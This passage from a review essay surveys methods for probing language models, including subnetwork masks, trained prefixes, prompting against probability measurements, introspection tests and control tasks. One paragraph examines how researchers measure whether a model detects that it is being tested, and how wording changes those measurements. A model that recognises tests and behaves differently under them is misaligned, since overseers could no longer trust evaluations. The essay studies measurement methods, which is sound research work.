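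The full model translated 47% of the indirect-object sentences correctly and none of the subject sentences. With subnetwork probing, Kumon and Yanaka found parts of the model that translated 91% of the indirect-object sentences and 57% of the subject sentences. They concluded that some part of the trained model implements an algorithm that can handle the new sentences, noting that the mask itself learns little of the task.

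But Kumon and Yanaka had trained the mask on the same kind of sentence that they had withheld from the model. The rise from 0% to 57% could mean that the mask uncovered a hidden ability, or that it learned one from those sentences. There is some evidence that a mask can't learn just anything. Subnetworks trained with the same method on logical forms got only 12% of the subject sentences right, averaged over three runs. Kumon and Yanaka also found that their subnetworks partly relied on solutions that don't use syntactic structure.

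### Removing the classification head

Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a model that together produce one particular behaviour, have taken the method further. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted subnetwork probing as a rival to their own search algorithm. One behaviour they studied is GPT-2's completion of "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model favours two-digit numbers above 17. They made three changes:

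- They dropped the classification head. GPT-2 already produces the behaviour as its next token, so there is nothing to classify. (Conmy and colleagues describe the head as a step after the mask, but Cao and colleagues trained them together.)
- They trained the mask to keep the subnetwork's next-token probabilities close to those of the full model, measured by KL divergence. This requires no labels.
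- They replaced switched-off activations with values from a similar prompt that lacks the pattern. Zeros can push a network into a state that it never reaches in normal use.

These changes remove the trained classifier, but they also limit the method to finding what produces behaviour the model already shows. It can't be used to study parts of speech in GPT-2, because GPT-2 never outputs a part-of-speech tag on its own.

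Removing the head also didn't stop the mask from fitting things that weren't there. Conmy and colleagues tested this with a two-layer transformer that can continue repeated sequences, such as predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". They scrambled the network's weights within each layer, which destroyed the ability but left the activations at about their usual size. They then used each method to search the scrambled network for a subnetwork whose predictions matched those of the original.

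Every method matched the predictions much better in the intact network. But subnetwork probing also made progress on the scrambled one, more so when it replaced activations with zeros than with values from another prompt. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that the method is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Their version has no head, so the fit must have come from the mask alone.

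### From instructions to a trained prefix

Li and colleagues used the same labels as ordinary probing but did not train a classifier. They wanted GPT-2 to label a word by predicting the next token, as it does to produce all its output. In preliminary experiments, they gave it instructions in English, such as a request to classify a named entity, followed by a list of categories, but GPT-2 did poorly.

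Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had run into the same problem. (This is a different Li, but Liang is the co-designer of control tasks.) Written task instructions had failed with GPT-2 and BART, a model used for summarising, and had worked only with the much larger GPT-3. Li and Liang still thought that the right context could steer a model without changing its weights. For instance, putting "Barack" before a gap makes "Obama" a likely continuation. They therefore used gradient descent to search for the context in a space much larger than the space of English instructions.

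A prompt in words is limited to the vectors that the model stores for its vocabulary, but a trained prompt can use any vectors, including ones that correspond to no word. Li and Liang went further and trained a separate set of vectors for each layer, which they called a *prefix*. The model treats these vectors as if they came from "virtual tokens" placed before the text. For generating descriptions of data tables with GPT-2, training a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

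### Probing one sentence with a prompt

Take the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", and suppose that the task is to label "Disney" as a type of named entity. The method of Li and colleagues goes like this:

1. They write a *pattern* consisting of the sentence, a separator, the span "Disney" and an end marker. A task with two spans, such as coreference, adds another separator and the second span.
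2. They extend GPT-2's vocabulary with the separator, the end marker and one new token for each label. There are 18 entity labels, so there are 18 label tokens, one of which stands for "organization". Each new token has a random vector that never changes.
3. They place a trained prefix before the pattern in every attention layer. The prefix is the same for all sentences in a task.
4. GPT-2 processes the pattern from left to right. At the end marker, the top layer produces a vector, and GPT-2 scores each possible next token by multiplying this vector with the token's row in its output matrix.
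5. They take the label token with the highest score as the answer.

During training, the algorithm adjusts the prefix to make the correct label token more probable. It changes nothing in GPT-2.

Li and colleagues invented label tokens because many label names, such as ARG1, aren't single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-2 therefore had no prior link between the new token for "organization" and organizations. A trained prefix can supply that link, which an instruction in words alone couldn't have done.

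The scoring step also resembles a linear probe, except that each label's row of weights is random and fixed, and training finds a prefix that makes GPT-2's last vector line up with the right row. The task-specific learning therefore happens in the prefix instead of the classifier's weights. Li and colleagues call the method "model-free", in the sense that it adds no separate probe model on top of GPT-2.

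### What a prefix does inside an attention head

For each token, an attention head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. If T is the length of the prefix, and its positions run from −T to −1, the head's output at position i becomes

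z̃ᵢ = Σⱼ softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)ⱼ vⱼ, with j running from −T to i,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. For the tokens of the pattern, GPT-2 computes the keys and values in the usual way. For the prefix, the keys kⱼ and values vⱼ are themselves the trained numbers. The prefix needs no queries, because nothing has to be computed at its positions.

Suppose a head at the end marker normally gives "Disney" a weight of 0.75 and the other tokens a combined weight of 0.25. A prefix that receives half of the attention reduces these weights to 0.375 and 0.125, and adds its own trained values with a combined weight of 0.5. More generally, if the prefix receives a share α of the attention, the output is (1 − α) times the original output plus a weighted sum of the prefix's values. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes this effect as re-weighting the original output and adding a bias that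 varies with the query.

The ratio between "Disney" and the other tokens is three to one both before and after the prefix is added. Petrov and colleagues argued from this kind of fixed ratio in 2023 that a prefix cannot change a model's attention pattern and can only bias what the attention layers output. That would suit probing, because GPT-2's original attention pattern would still determine which tokens the answer draws on. But the ratio is fixed only within a single layer, because the added values change the vectors that go into the next layer, which then computes different queries and keys. In experiments on large models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that prefixes did change attention patterns significantly, and more so when the prefix was long compared with the input. Li and colleagues used 200 virtual tokens for the single-span tasks, many more than most sentences contain.

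### Results on GPT-2

Li and colleagues compared three methods on the five edge-probing tasks. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 117 million weights, and a copy with randomly reset weights. The MLP probe had two layers with 512 hidden units and took as input a learned weighted mixture of GPT-2's layers. The linear probe used only the last layer. They trained each method for one pass through the training data.

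The table shows accuracy in per cent, first on pretrained and then on random GPT-2. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

| Task | Prompting: pretrained / random | MLP probe: pretrained / random | Linear probe: pretrained / random | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.28 / 13.14 | 94.01 / 47.89 | 89.56 / 38.84 | 12.58 |
| Constituents | 86.66 / 35.98 | 82.09 / 45.24 | 71.32 / 42.67 | 35.66 |
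| Named entities | 93.81 / 15.91 | 88.43 / 35.87 | 87.81 / 29.81 | 15.91 |
| Semantic roles | 85.46 / 33.36 | 84.13 / 53.05 | 77.43 / 47.99 | 33.36 |
| Coreference | 90.54 / 78.33 | 87.05 / 78.33 | 81.21 / 78.33 | 78.33 |

Prompting has the highest accuracy on the pretrained model in all five tasks, though it leads the MLP by only a quarter of a point on part of speech. On the random model, it does no better or barely better than always giving the most common label. All three methods scored the same on coreference with the random model, so that task can't be used to distinguish them there.

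This combination is unusual because a weaker probe usually scores lower on both models. The linear probe does so here compared with the MLP, except on coreference, where the two score the same on the random model. The subnetwork probe had also shown the combination on named entities and, with the fully reset model, on parsing. Li and colleagues concluded that prompting "learns much less about the task on its own" than ordinary probes. They therefore consider it the more selective method, and they take its high accuracy on pretrained GPT-2 as confirmation that the model encodes the five properties.

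They qualified this conclusion by noting that the prefix has trained parameters, so it could still learn the task. On the random model, it did at least learn which label is most common. They couldn't fully explain why prompting did worst on the random model and best on the pretrained one. They suggested that a prefix works from inside the network and depends on the network's own processing, so it can redirect useful computation in a pretrained model, while the noise in a random model interferes with learning.

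### Does a prefix only bring out what is already there?

A theory of prompting gives some support to Li and colleagues. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pretrained network as a predictor that was trained on many tasks and infers the current one from the text so far. A prompt supplies evidence about the task, and with enough evidence the predictor can settle on one task from its training and perform it as well as possible. But no prompt can add a substantially new task to those it learned in training, and prompts may also fail when the target is a mixture of several tasks.

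Genewein and colleagues tested this with networks they had trained to predict coin flips, using coins with every possible bias. A trained prefix of six vectors was enough to make the networks predict optimally for a coin that lands on one side 20% of the time. For a mixture of two coins, with biases of 20% and 80%, prefixes could not produce optimal predictions, but adjusting the networks' weights could. They also cite later work by Petrov and colleagues, who found that prefixes can bring out skills a pretrained model already has but can't teach it new ones.

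If this carries over to GPT-2, a prefix that labels 94% of named entities correctly must be drawing on something GPT-2 had learned. It is hard to say whether it does. Genewein and colleagues note that it isn't easy to tell which tasks count as new for large models, and Li and colleagues' own prefix reached 74% accuracy on a control task with random labels, higher than either classifier.

Genewein and colleagues also found that trained prefixes could turn *untrained* transformers into good predictors of coin flips. This task is very different from the one on which prefixes failed with random GPT-2. For a single coin with a known bias, the ideal predictor gives the same probabilities at every flip, whatever came before, so a prefix can succeed by forcing a constant output. The prefix on random GPT-2 did much the same when it produced the most common label every time. Neither result shows what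 a prefix could learn in a random network when the right answer depends on the input.

### The prompt sees more of the sentence

Prompting and the ordinary probes in this experiment differ in the context available to them, as well as in whether they use a classifier. The ordinary probes used GPT-2's representation of the span, which contains nothing about the words that follow. The prompt repeats the span after the full sentence, so before GPT-2 answers, it has processed every word of the sentence and a reminder of which span to label.

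The difference is greatest at the start of a sentence. "Washington" refers to a place in "Washington is cold in winter" and to a team in "Washington beat Dallas by ten points". GPT-2's representation of the word is identical in the two sentences, at every layer, because no words come before it. An ordinary probe must therefore give both the same label. In the prompt, "Washington" appears a second time, after "is cold in winter" or "beat Dallas by ten points", so its representation there can reflect those words. The same applies to "that" in the Disney sentence.

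So some of prompting's lead on pretrained GPT-2 might come from the extra words rather than the method of extraction. This is an inference from how GPT-2 works. Li and colleagues don't discuss it, and no published experiment appears to have measured it for their method, but several studies have found that the missing right-hand context matters for models of this kind.

The closest parallel is *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, by Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024). They gave left-to-right models the same text twice and took the representations from the second copy, where even the first words' representations can reflect the last words. This improved results on a standard benchmark for text representations by over 9% without further training, but by only about 0.7% after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' pattern repeats only the span, not the whole sentence, but it gives the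 second copy the same advantage.

Work on labelling tokens has reached similar conclusions. Dukić and Šnajder (2024), in *Looking Right is Sometimes Right*, suspected that left-to-right models do poorly at such tasks because they can't use the words to the right. When they removed this restriction in some or all layers during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to about that of the best labelling systems. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) reports a large gain in labelling named entities from removing the restriction in every layer of Llama 2, although the model had never used right-hand context in pretraining. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, got even better results by keeping the restriction and repeating the input. All three results come from fine-tuned models, so they don't show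 how much a frozen GPT-2 would gain.

The gaps between prompting and the MLP probe fit this explanation only loosely. The largest gap, 5.4 points, is on named entities, where later words often determine what a name refers to. The smallest gap is on part of speech, which mostly depends on the word itself. But prompting also leads by 4.6 points on constituents, where the span usually contains most of the evidence for its label.

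The MLP probe may also have been undertrained, since it made only one pass through the data. It scored 88.4% on named entities using GPT-2, while Tenney and colleagues had reached an F1 of 92.0 using ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but missing context can't explain why GPT-2 would do worse than those vectors.

Prompting is at a disadvantage in one respect, because an ordinary probe receives the position of the span, while the prompt only repeats its words. Li and colleagues' example for semantic roles repeats "is", which occurs twice in the Disney sentence, without indicating which occurrence to label. The correct role can depend on the occurrence, so prompting might have done better on some sentences if the pattern had marked the position.

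### The random model is not a fair comparison either

Scores on random GPT-2 also depend on the position from which each method reads the answer. The ordinary probes received the representation of the span. Even in a random transformer, each layer adds to a token's vector without erasing it, so much of the word's original vector survives to the top layer. A probe can use it to identify the word and memorise its usual label, as Zhang and Bowman had suggested.

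Prompting reads its answer from the end marker, whose own vector is the same in every example. Attention heads must carry any information about "Disney" to that position. In a random network, these heads have not learned which tokens matter, so they probably mix "Disney" with all the other words in the pattern. A score of 15.91% on named entities may therefore mean that little information about the word's identity reached the end marker, and it would be wrong to attribute the low score entirely to the prefix's inability to learn.

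To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same pattern through GPT-2 without a prefix and train a linear probe on the vector at the end marker. This probe would have the same access to the sentence as the prompt. If it matched prompting on the pretrained model and did no better than always guessing the most common label on the random model, the pattern would explain prompting's advantage. If it did clearly worse than prompting on the pretrained model, or clearly better on the random one, the case that the prefix makes the difference would be stronger.

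## The case for asking in words, with nothing trained

A trained prefix might still learn part of the task from its training labels, but a question in ordinary language has no trained parameters. The researcher writes the question and the model answers with its weights unchanged, so the answer must come from the model or the prompt.

The early version of this idea was the cloze prompt, a sentence with a blank. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, a test that presents facts as sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" and checks which word the model makes most probable. This suits BERT, but the blank holds only one word, and tagging requires a label for every word in a sentence. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, devised a way to prompt for a whole sequence of labels.

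### Tagging from ten examples

They call the method structured prompting, and it works like this:

1. The prompt opens with ten example sentences, each with a copy that has a tag for every word.
2. Next comes the new sentence, say "Soon she was running the office", and then its first word again, "Soon".
3. The model gives a probability to each permitted tag as the continuation, and the researcher takes the most probable one.
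4. The researcher adds this tag and the next word, "she", to the prompt, and the model labels "she". This continues to the end of the sentence.

The whole sentence appears before the first tag, so the model can use the words on both sides of the one it is tagging, as it could with Li and colleagues' pattern. When Blevins and colleagues stopped repeating each word and asked for the tags alone, the part-of-speech score of GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, fell by 84%.

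The main model was GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights. Given ten example sentences, it tagged the part of speech correctly for 83.6% of words. That beat a table of each word's most frequent tag, even though the table drew on the full training set. GPT-NeoX also beat the table on named entities, with an F1 of 58.1, but fell 4.2 points short of it on chunking, which means dividing a sentence into short phrases. With no examples, it got about 17% of the parts of speech right, compared with 5.8% for random guessing.

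Li and colleagues' trained prefix reached 94% on parts of speech with a GPT-2 less than a hundredth of that size. The two experiments used different corpora and tags, which may explain the gap. If not, either plain prompts leave a good deal of a model's knowledge unused, or the prefix learned some of the task from its training labels.

### Changing the names of the labels

GPT-NeoX could also have learned the task from the ten examples. To find out what the model was relying on, Blevins and colleagues kept the examples but changed the label names. They tried English words such as "adjective", arbitrary numbers from 11 upwards, and a shuffled version in which each class took another class's name, so that all nouns might be tagged as determiners.

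| Label names | Part of speech (accuracy) | Named entities (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tags | 83.6 | 58.1 |
| English words | 78.1 | 56.9 |
| Arbitrary numbers | 62.0 | 40.4 |
| Shuffled tags | 41.4 | 19.8 |

Shuffling the tags lowered performance the most, because the model often ignored the examples. In 61% of its errors, it gave the word's true tag instead of the shuffled one used in the examples. It had evidently learned the tags already, and Blevins and colleagues traced this to its training data. GPT-NeoX was trained on the Pile, a huge text collection that includes material from GitHub, where the treebanks are available for download. The tag for nouns occurs there about 33,000 times in treebank format. They found no copies of the test sentences, but the model had still been trained on plenty of labelled data. They suggest that the 5.4-point gap between the original tags and the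 English words measures how much this exposure helped with tagging parts of speech.

The arbitrary numbers are more informative. Nothing in GPT-NeoX's training should have linked 14 to verbs, so it must have learned at least that link from the examples. Blevins and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of linguistic structure goes beyond memorised task data. That seems right, since a lookup table built from ten sentences would contain too few words to explain all of the 62%. But it would cover many of the common words and punctuation marks that make up much of any text. Unlike a control task, shuffling the tags keeps the grammatical classes intact, because all nouns still share one label. It therefore can't show how much the model learned from the examples.

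A prompt can also supply knowledge. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a large model write a short explanation of a grammatical rule, then put it in the prompt of a model that had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. Adding the explanation alone cut the average gap between small and large models by 20%. When the small models also wrote out their reasoning, the gap shrank from 13.0 points to 5.8. The models' weights did not change, but some of the knowledge the small models used came from the prompt.

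### When the answer and the probabilities disagree

The opposite problem is that a model may answer questions badly even on something it handles well. Researchers can check for this without asking it anything, because a language model gives a probability to any sentence. If it gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", it has picked up something about agreement. The sentences form a *minimal pair*, alike except for the point under test, so length and vocabulary hardly affect the comparison.

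Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared such direct measurements with *metalinguistic* prompts, which ask the model about language. They used three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Each task had one direct measurement and three wordings of the prompt:

| Task | Material | Example of a prompt |
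|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | "What word is most likely to come next?" |
| Choose the more plausible word | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | The same question, with the two words as options |
| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs | "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" |

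The direct measurement gave the best result in nearly every case. Prompts did better when they showed both sentences than when they asked about one at a time. The two kinds of measurement also correlated less as the task became less like next-word prediction, and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer. Hu and Levy concluded that a failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested.

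The comparison put the prompts at a disadvantage in one respect. For single sentences, the model had to make "Yes" more probable than "No" if the sentence was good, and less probable if it was bad. A model that always favours "Yes" scores 50% on this measure, even if it always favours "Yes" more strongly for the good sentence than for the bad one. The direct measurement has no such threshold because it only compares the probabilities of the two sentences.

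One exception was a small follow-up in Mandarin, in which GPT-3.5 chose the better of two sentences about 80% of the time when prompted and 60% of the time by probability. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some Chinese text in its context before its probabilities for Chinese sentences mean much.

### Does a model have special access to its own knowledge?

Prompted answers and probabilities might disagree on many items and still be related. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for that relation in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. For a minimal pair S₁ and S₂, the direct preference is

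ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

For the prompted preference, the model has to answer "1" or "2". Models can favour one position, so the researchers ask twice, with S₁ listed first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂, and average:

ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)].

If a model has access to its own knowledge, its ΔMeta should follow its ΔDirect. But that match alone wouldn't show such access, because two good models agree about most sentences anyway. Song and colleagues asked whether model A's answers predict A's own probabilities better than they predict those of a near-identical model B. If, for example, A's answers correlate at 0.20 both with A's probabilities and with those of a twin that differs only in the random numbers at the start of its training, then A has no special access to itself. Some of the OLMo models in the study were twins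 of this kind.

The study used 1,048 minimal pairs and eight prompts. All models scored above chance with both methods, so they could handle the questions. But the two methods agreed poorly on individual items, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

To test self-access, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed at least a little. The correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of its twins or of other models in its family. Once the analysis allowed for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in ordinary and nonsensical text, gave the same result.

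Song and colleagues present this as a null result and allow that other models might behave differently. With correlations this low, a small advantage for self-prediction would also be hard to detect. Still, the experiment is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace probes with prompts. The prompted answers contained information about grammar, but they were not a readout of the knowledge the model uses to produce text.

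### Larger models answer better

Hu and Levy's ranking of the two methods has not held up for large models. In Song and colleagues' study, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when tested by probability, while larger models were more accurate when prompted. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, examined a subtler question and found a similar change within newer model families.

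Pasternak tested 17 models, with 0.6 to 35 billion weights, on where emphasis belongs in an answer. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold type. Probabilities beat chance for every model and beat the prompts for the smaller ones. For some larger models, a prompt that offered both sentences did better, and one such prompt gave the highest score, 95.3%, on Gemma 4 31B. Prompts that asked about one sentence at a time did worst. A general lean towards "Yes" can't explain this, because the scoring compared answers across each pair, which cancels out that lean.

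Pasternak thinks probabilities were less accurate because models rarely produce emphasis unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable for a reason unrelated to grammar. In a prompt, the emphasis is part of the input, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to write it. To test this, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell under both methods, but it fell less for the two-sentence prompts, which now significantly beat probabilities in twelve cases instead of five.

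On this account, probabilities test something like production, prompts test something like comprehension, and neither is the true measure of what a model knows. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of how models interpret words such as "some" (which often implies "not all"), also favours prompts in general, but none of the three wordings it tried was consistently the best.

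### What the activations hold and the answers leave out

Both methods use the model's output, and a probe can find information in the activations that never reaches the output. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a linear probe to tell 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies with words randomly inserted, deleted or shuffled. On standard tests of English grammar, the probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the model's probabilities did.

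That probe learned from labels, so the old objection applies. But its training examples were English, and it also worked in other languages. On Swedish, with the model Gemma 2 9B, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.66 for probabilities. It is hard to see how a linear probe could have learned Swedish grammar from scrambled English. The probe also did worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which suggests that it was detecting grammar and not just how likely a sentence is. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probabilities were more accurate in all four models tested.

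*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels directly in three models that process both images and text. The researchers showed each model a scene and asked for a one-word answer to a question like "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes on the activations at each layer and on the *logits*, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

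Probes on the activations could recover almost everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of objects the question never mentioned. The model's reply is a single "Yes" or "No", and probes on the logits for those two words recovered mainly things that affect the answer, such as whether the image was blurred. Probes given more of the top logits could also recover the sphere's size and material.

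So a model's failure to report a property is poor evidence that its activations lack it. But Fedzechkina and colleagues claim only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### How far the wording decides the result

Wording can also affect studies of activations, even without training. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a popular way of measuring whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers average the model's activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. The model's score is how well this direction separates new examples of both kinds, and researchers have compared these scores across models of different sizes.

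Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then wrapped the same task text in all 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, one combination gave a correlation of +0.94 between score and model size. Changing only the ordinary-use wording gave −0.82. The correlation was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this correlation, and both of their results fall within this range.

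Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. That figure covers four models of one family, which may not differ much, but the sign also flipped with the wording in two other families. Decisions that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to include, mattered even more. When Noël added 12 versions of the procedure to the analysis, differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variation, the largest single share.

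A prompt that asks for parts of speech is fully exposed to this problem, while a part-of-speech probe is less exposed because it works on ordinary sentences with no prompt text around them. Blevins and colleagues found that minor format changes made little difference, but the choice of the ten examples changed GPT-NeoX's part-of-speech accuracy by up to 4.8 points, so a single prompt is a weak basis for comparing models.

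### Models that describe activations

The recent methods LatentQA and Activation Oracles try to combine a probe's access to activations with the convenience of asking in words. The researcher runs a text through the model under study, takes activation vectors from it, and feeds them, along with a question in English, to a language model that answers questions about them. Unlike a probe, the answering model isn't limited to one property and a fixed list of labels.

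But researchers have to train the answering model to read activations, so these methods lose the advantage of training nothing. The answering model is in effect a probe with billions of weights and extensive world knowledge. If it correctly replies that "running" is a verb in "Soon she was running the office", we still can't tell whether the vectors encode the part of speech. They may only encode which words the sentence contains, and a model that has learned English can work out the rest.

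A natural control is to give the answering model the plain text in place of the activations. If it answers equally well, its success with the activations doesn't show that they add anything to the text. Questions about something the text doesn't reveal are therefore a better test than questions about what it says.

Models explain their own activations better than other models do, which some researchers see as a different kind of evidence. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which training a model to explain itself took much less data than training another model to explain it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) replies that this follows from the architecture, because a model already computes with its own kind of vectors, which another model must first learn to translate. The advantage would then come from easier extraction and wouldn't show that the model has any special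 awareness of itself.

Experiments that change the activations directly are more convincing. In concept injection, researchers add a concept's activation pattern while the model is running and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe their internal state accurately in such tests, but not consistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes the activations at different positions while keeping the visible text the same, and checks whether the model reports the right position. A correct report can't come from the text, because the text doesn't change.

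## Which test shows that a probe has learned the task?

Asking a language model a question in plain words involves no training on labels, but the answer is a poor guide to what the model's activations contain. Measuring the activations more precisely still requires training on labels, and researchers then need to know how much of the result was learned from those labels. The two standard tests for this, the random-model baseline and the control task, lead to opposite conclusions about prompting with a trained prefix.

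Li and colleagues ran both tests on the same three methods. The table shows each method's accuracy (in per cent) on the real part-of-speech tags and on the control task's random tags, along with its selectivity (in percentage points).

| Model | Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| | MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
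| | Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| | MLP probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| | Linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| None | Most common label | 12.58 | 6.58 | 6.00 |

A good method should score low on random GPT-2, because a network with random weights has learned no grammar. By that standard, prompting is the best of the three methods and the MLP probe is the worst. A good method should also have high selectivity on the pretrained model, where the linear probe is the best and prompting is the worst. The linear probe does better than the MLP probe on both tests, so the two rankings differ only in where prompting falls.

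### Where the random tags are stored

The control result surprised Li and colleagues, and they questioned control tasks. The usual reasoning is that no representation contains the random tags, so accuracy on them measures only the probe. If that were true, they argued, a method should learn the tags equally well from any representation. When they repeated the control task on random GPT-2, accuracy fell by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe. They concluded that control accuracy also depends on the representation, and they proposed this as the explanation for the contradiction.

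The finding is right, but Hewitt and Liang had already made the same point. They wrote that a probe must identify the word from its vector before it can output the word's tag, although they also wrote that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". They compared probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. Their control accuracies also differed between ELMo's layers.

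Hewitt and Liang's two statements are compatible because a control task has two steps. The method has to identify the word, say "office", and then recall that "office" is an adverb. A language model can make the first step easier or harder. It can't help with the second, because "office" became an adverb by a random draw that nothing in GPT-2's training text reflects. The link between the word and its tag must therefore be in the numbers that the researchers trained on the control labels, which for prompting means the prefix. However much GPT-2 helped with identifying words, the prefix learned arbitrary tags for about three quarters of the tokens. (It may have needed far fewer than three quarters of the words in the vocabulary, since a small number of common words make up much of any text.)

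So it is hard to argue that a prefix learns much less than a classifier. But the control task doesn't prove that a prefix learns more, because the three methods use different parts of GPT-2. The linear probe, unlike the MLP, uses only the last layer. Pretraining shaped that layer to predict the next word, and it may represent the current word less clearly, which could explain some of the linear probe's high selectivity. Prompting repeats the word just before the answer. Given these differences, a five-point gap in control accuracy is too small to rank prompting against the MLP.

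### What failure on random weights means

The control results on random GPT-2 weaken the case for the random-model baseline more than the case for control tasks. In pretrained GPT-2, prompting learned the random tags for 74% of tokens. In random GPT-2, it scored 7.7%, about one point more than always giving the most common tag. The tags were equally arbitrary in both networks, so GPT-2's knowledge of grammar can't explain the difference. The prefix evidently fails to learn things in random GPT-2 that it learns quite well in pretrained GPT-2. Its 13% score on the *real* tags in random GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about how much it learns from those tags in pretrained GPT-2.

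As Li and colleagues suggested, the prefix probably scores low because it has to work through the network's own layers, and the noise in a random network interferes with it. If so, the low score doesn't show that the prefix would learn little without that noise.

The baseline probably understates the MLP probe's capacity as well. On random GPT-2, this probe scored almost the same on real and random tags (47.9% and 45.7%), so it may have memorised one label per word in both tasks. But on the pretrained model, it predicted the random tags correctly for 69.6% of tokens.

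Selectivity is also misleading on the random network. Prompting has the highest selectivity there, 5.5 points, although it has learned almost nothing. Always choosing the most common tag would give a selectivity of 6.0 points, because the most common real tag is more frequent than the most common random tag.

### Prompts that predict facts from other facts

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, had run into the same problem with LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test of facts. Other researchers had raised BERT's scores on it by training prompts on a separate set of facts. This seemed safe because learning where Dante was born should not reveal where John Donne was born.

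Zhong and colleagues developed OptiPrompt, which replaces the words around the blank with vectors trained by gradient descent. BERT predicted 48.6% of the facts with these prompts, compared with 31.1% with prompts written by people and 42.2% with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for a string of real tokens.

But some of the answers could be guessed from the training facts. A classifier that uses no language model, and only counts which words in a name go with which answers, predicted 24.6% of the test facts. It had learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA, and that the BMW M Coupe is made by BMW. Some answers were also very common. Antarctica was the answer to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on.

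Zhong and colleagues also trained prompts on a BERT with randomly reset weights to find out whether trained prompts exploit such patterns. OptiPrompt still got some facts right, mostly by always producing the most common answer. AutoPrompt got none right, although it can learn from its training data. On pretrained BERT, it found prompts for six kinds of fact that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, built from the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position a person held. Zhong and colleagues had suspected that random networks are harder to train prompts on and could hide what a prompt learns, as the random-model baseline did for AutoPrompt.

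They then labelled a test fact *easy* if the word-counting classifier could predict it, or if BERT could predict it after being fine-tuned from reset weights or reset word vectors. They labelled all other test facts *hard*. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
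| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

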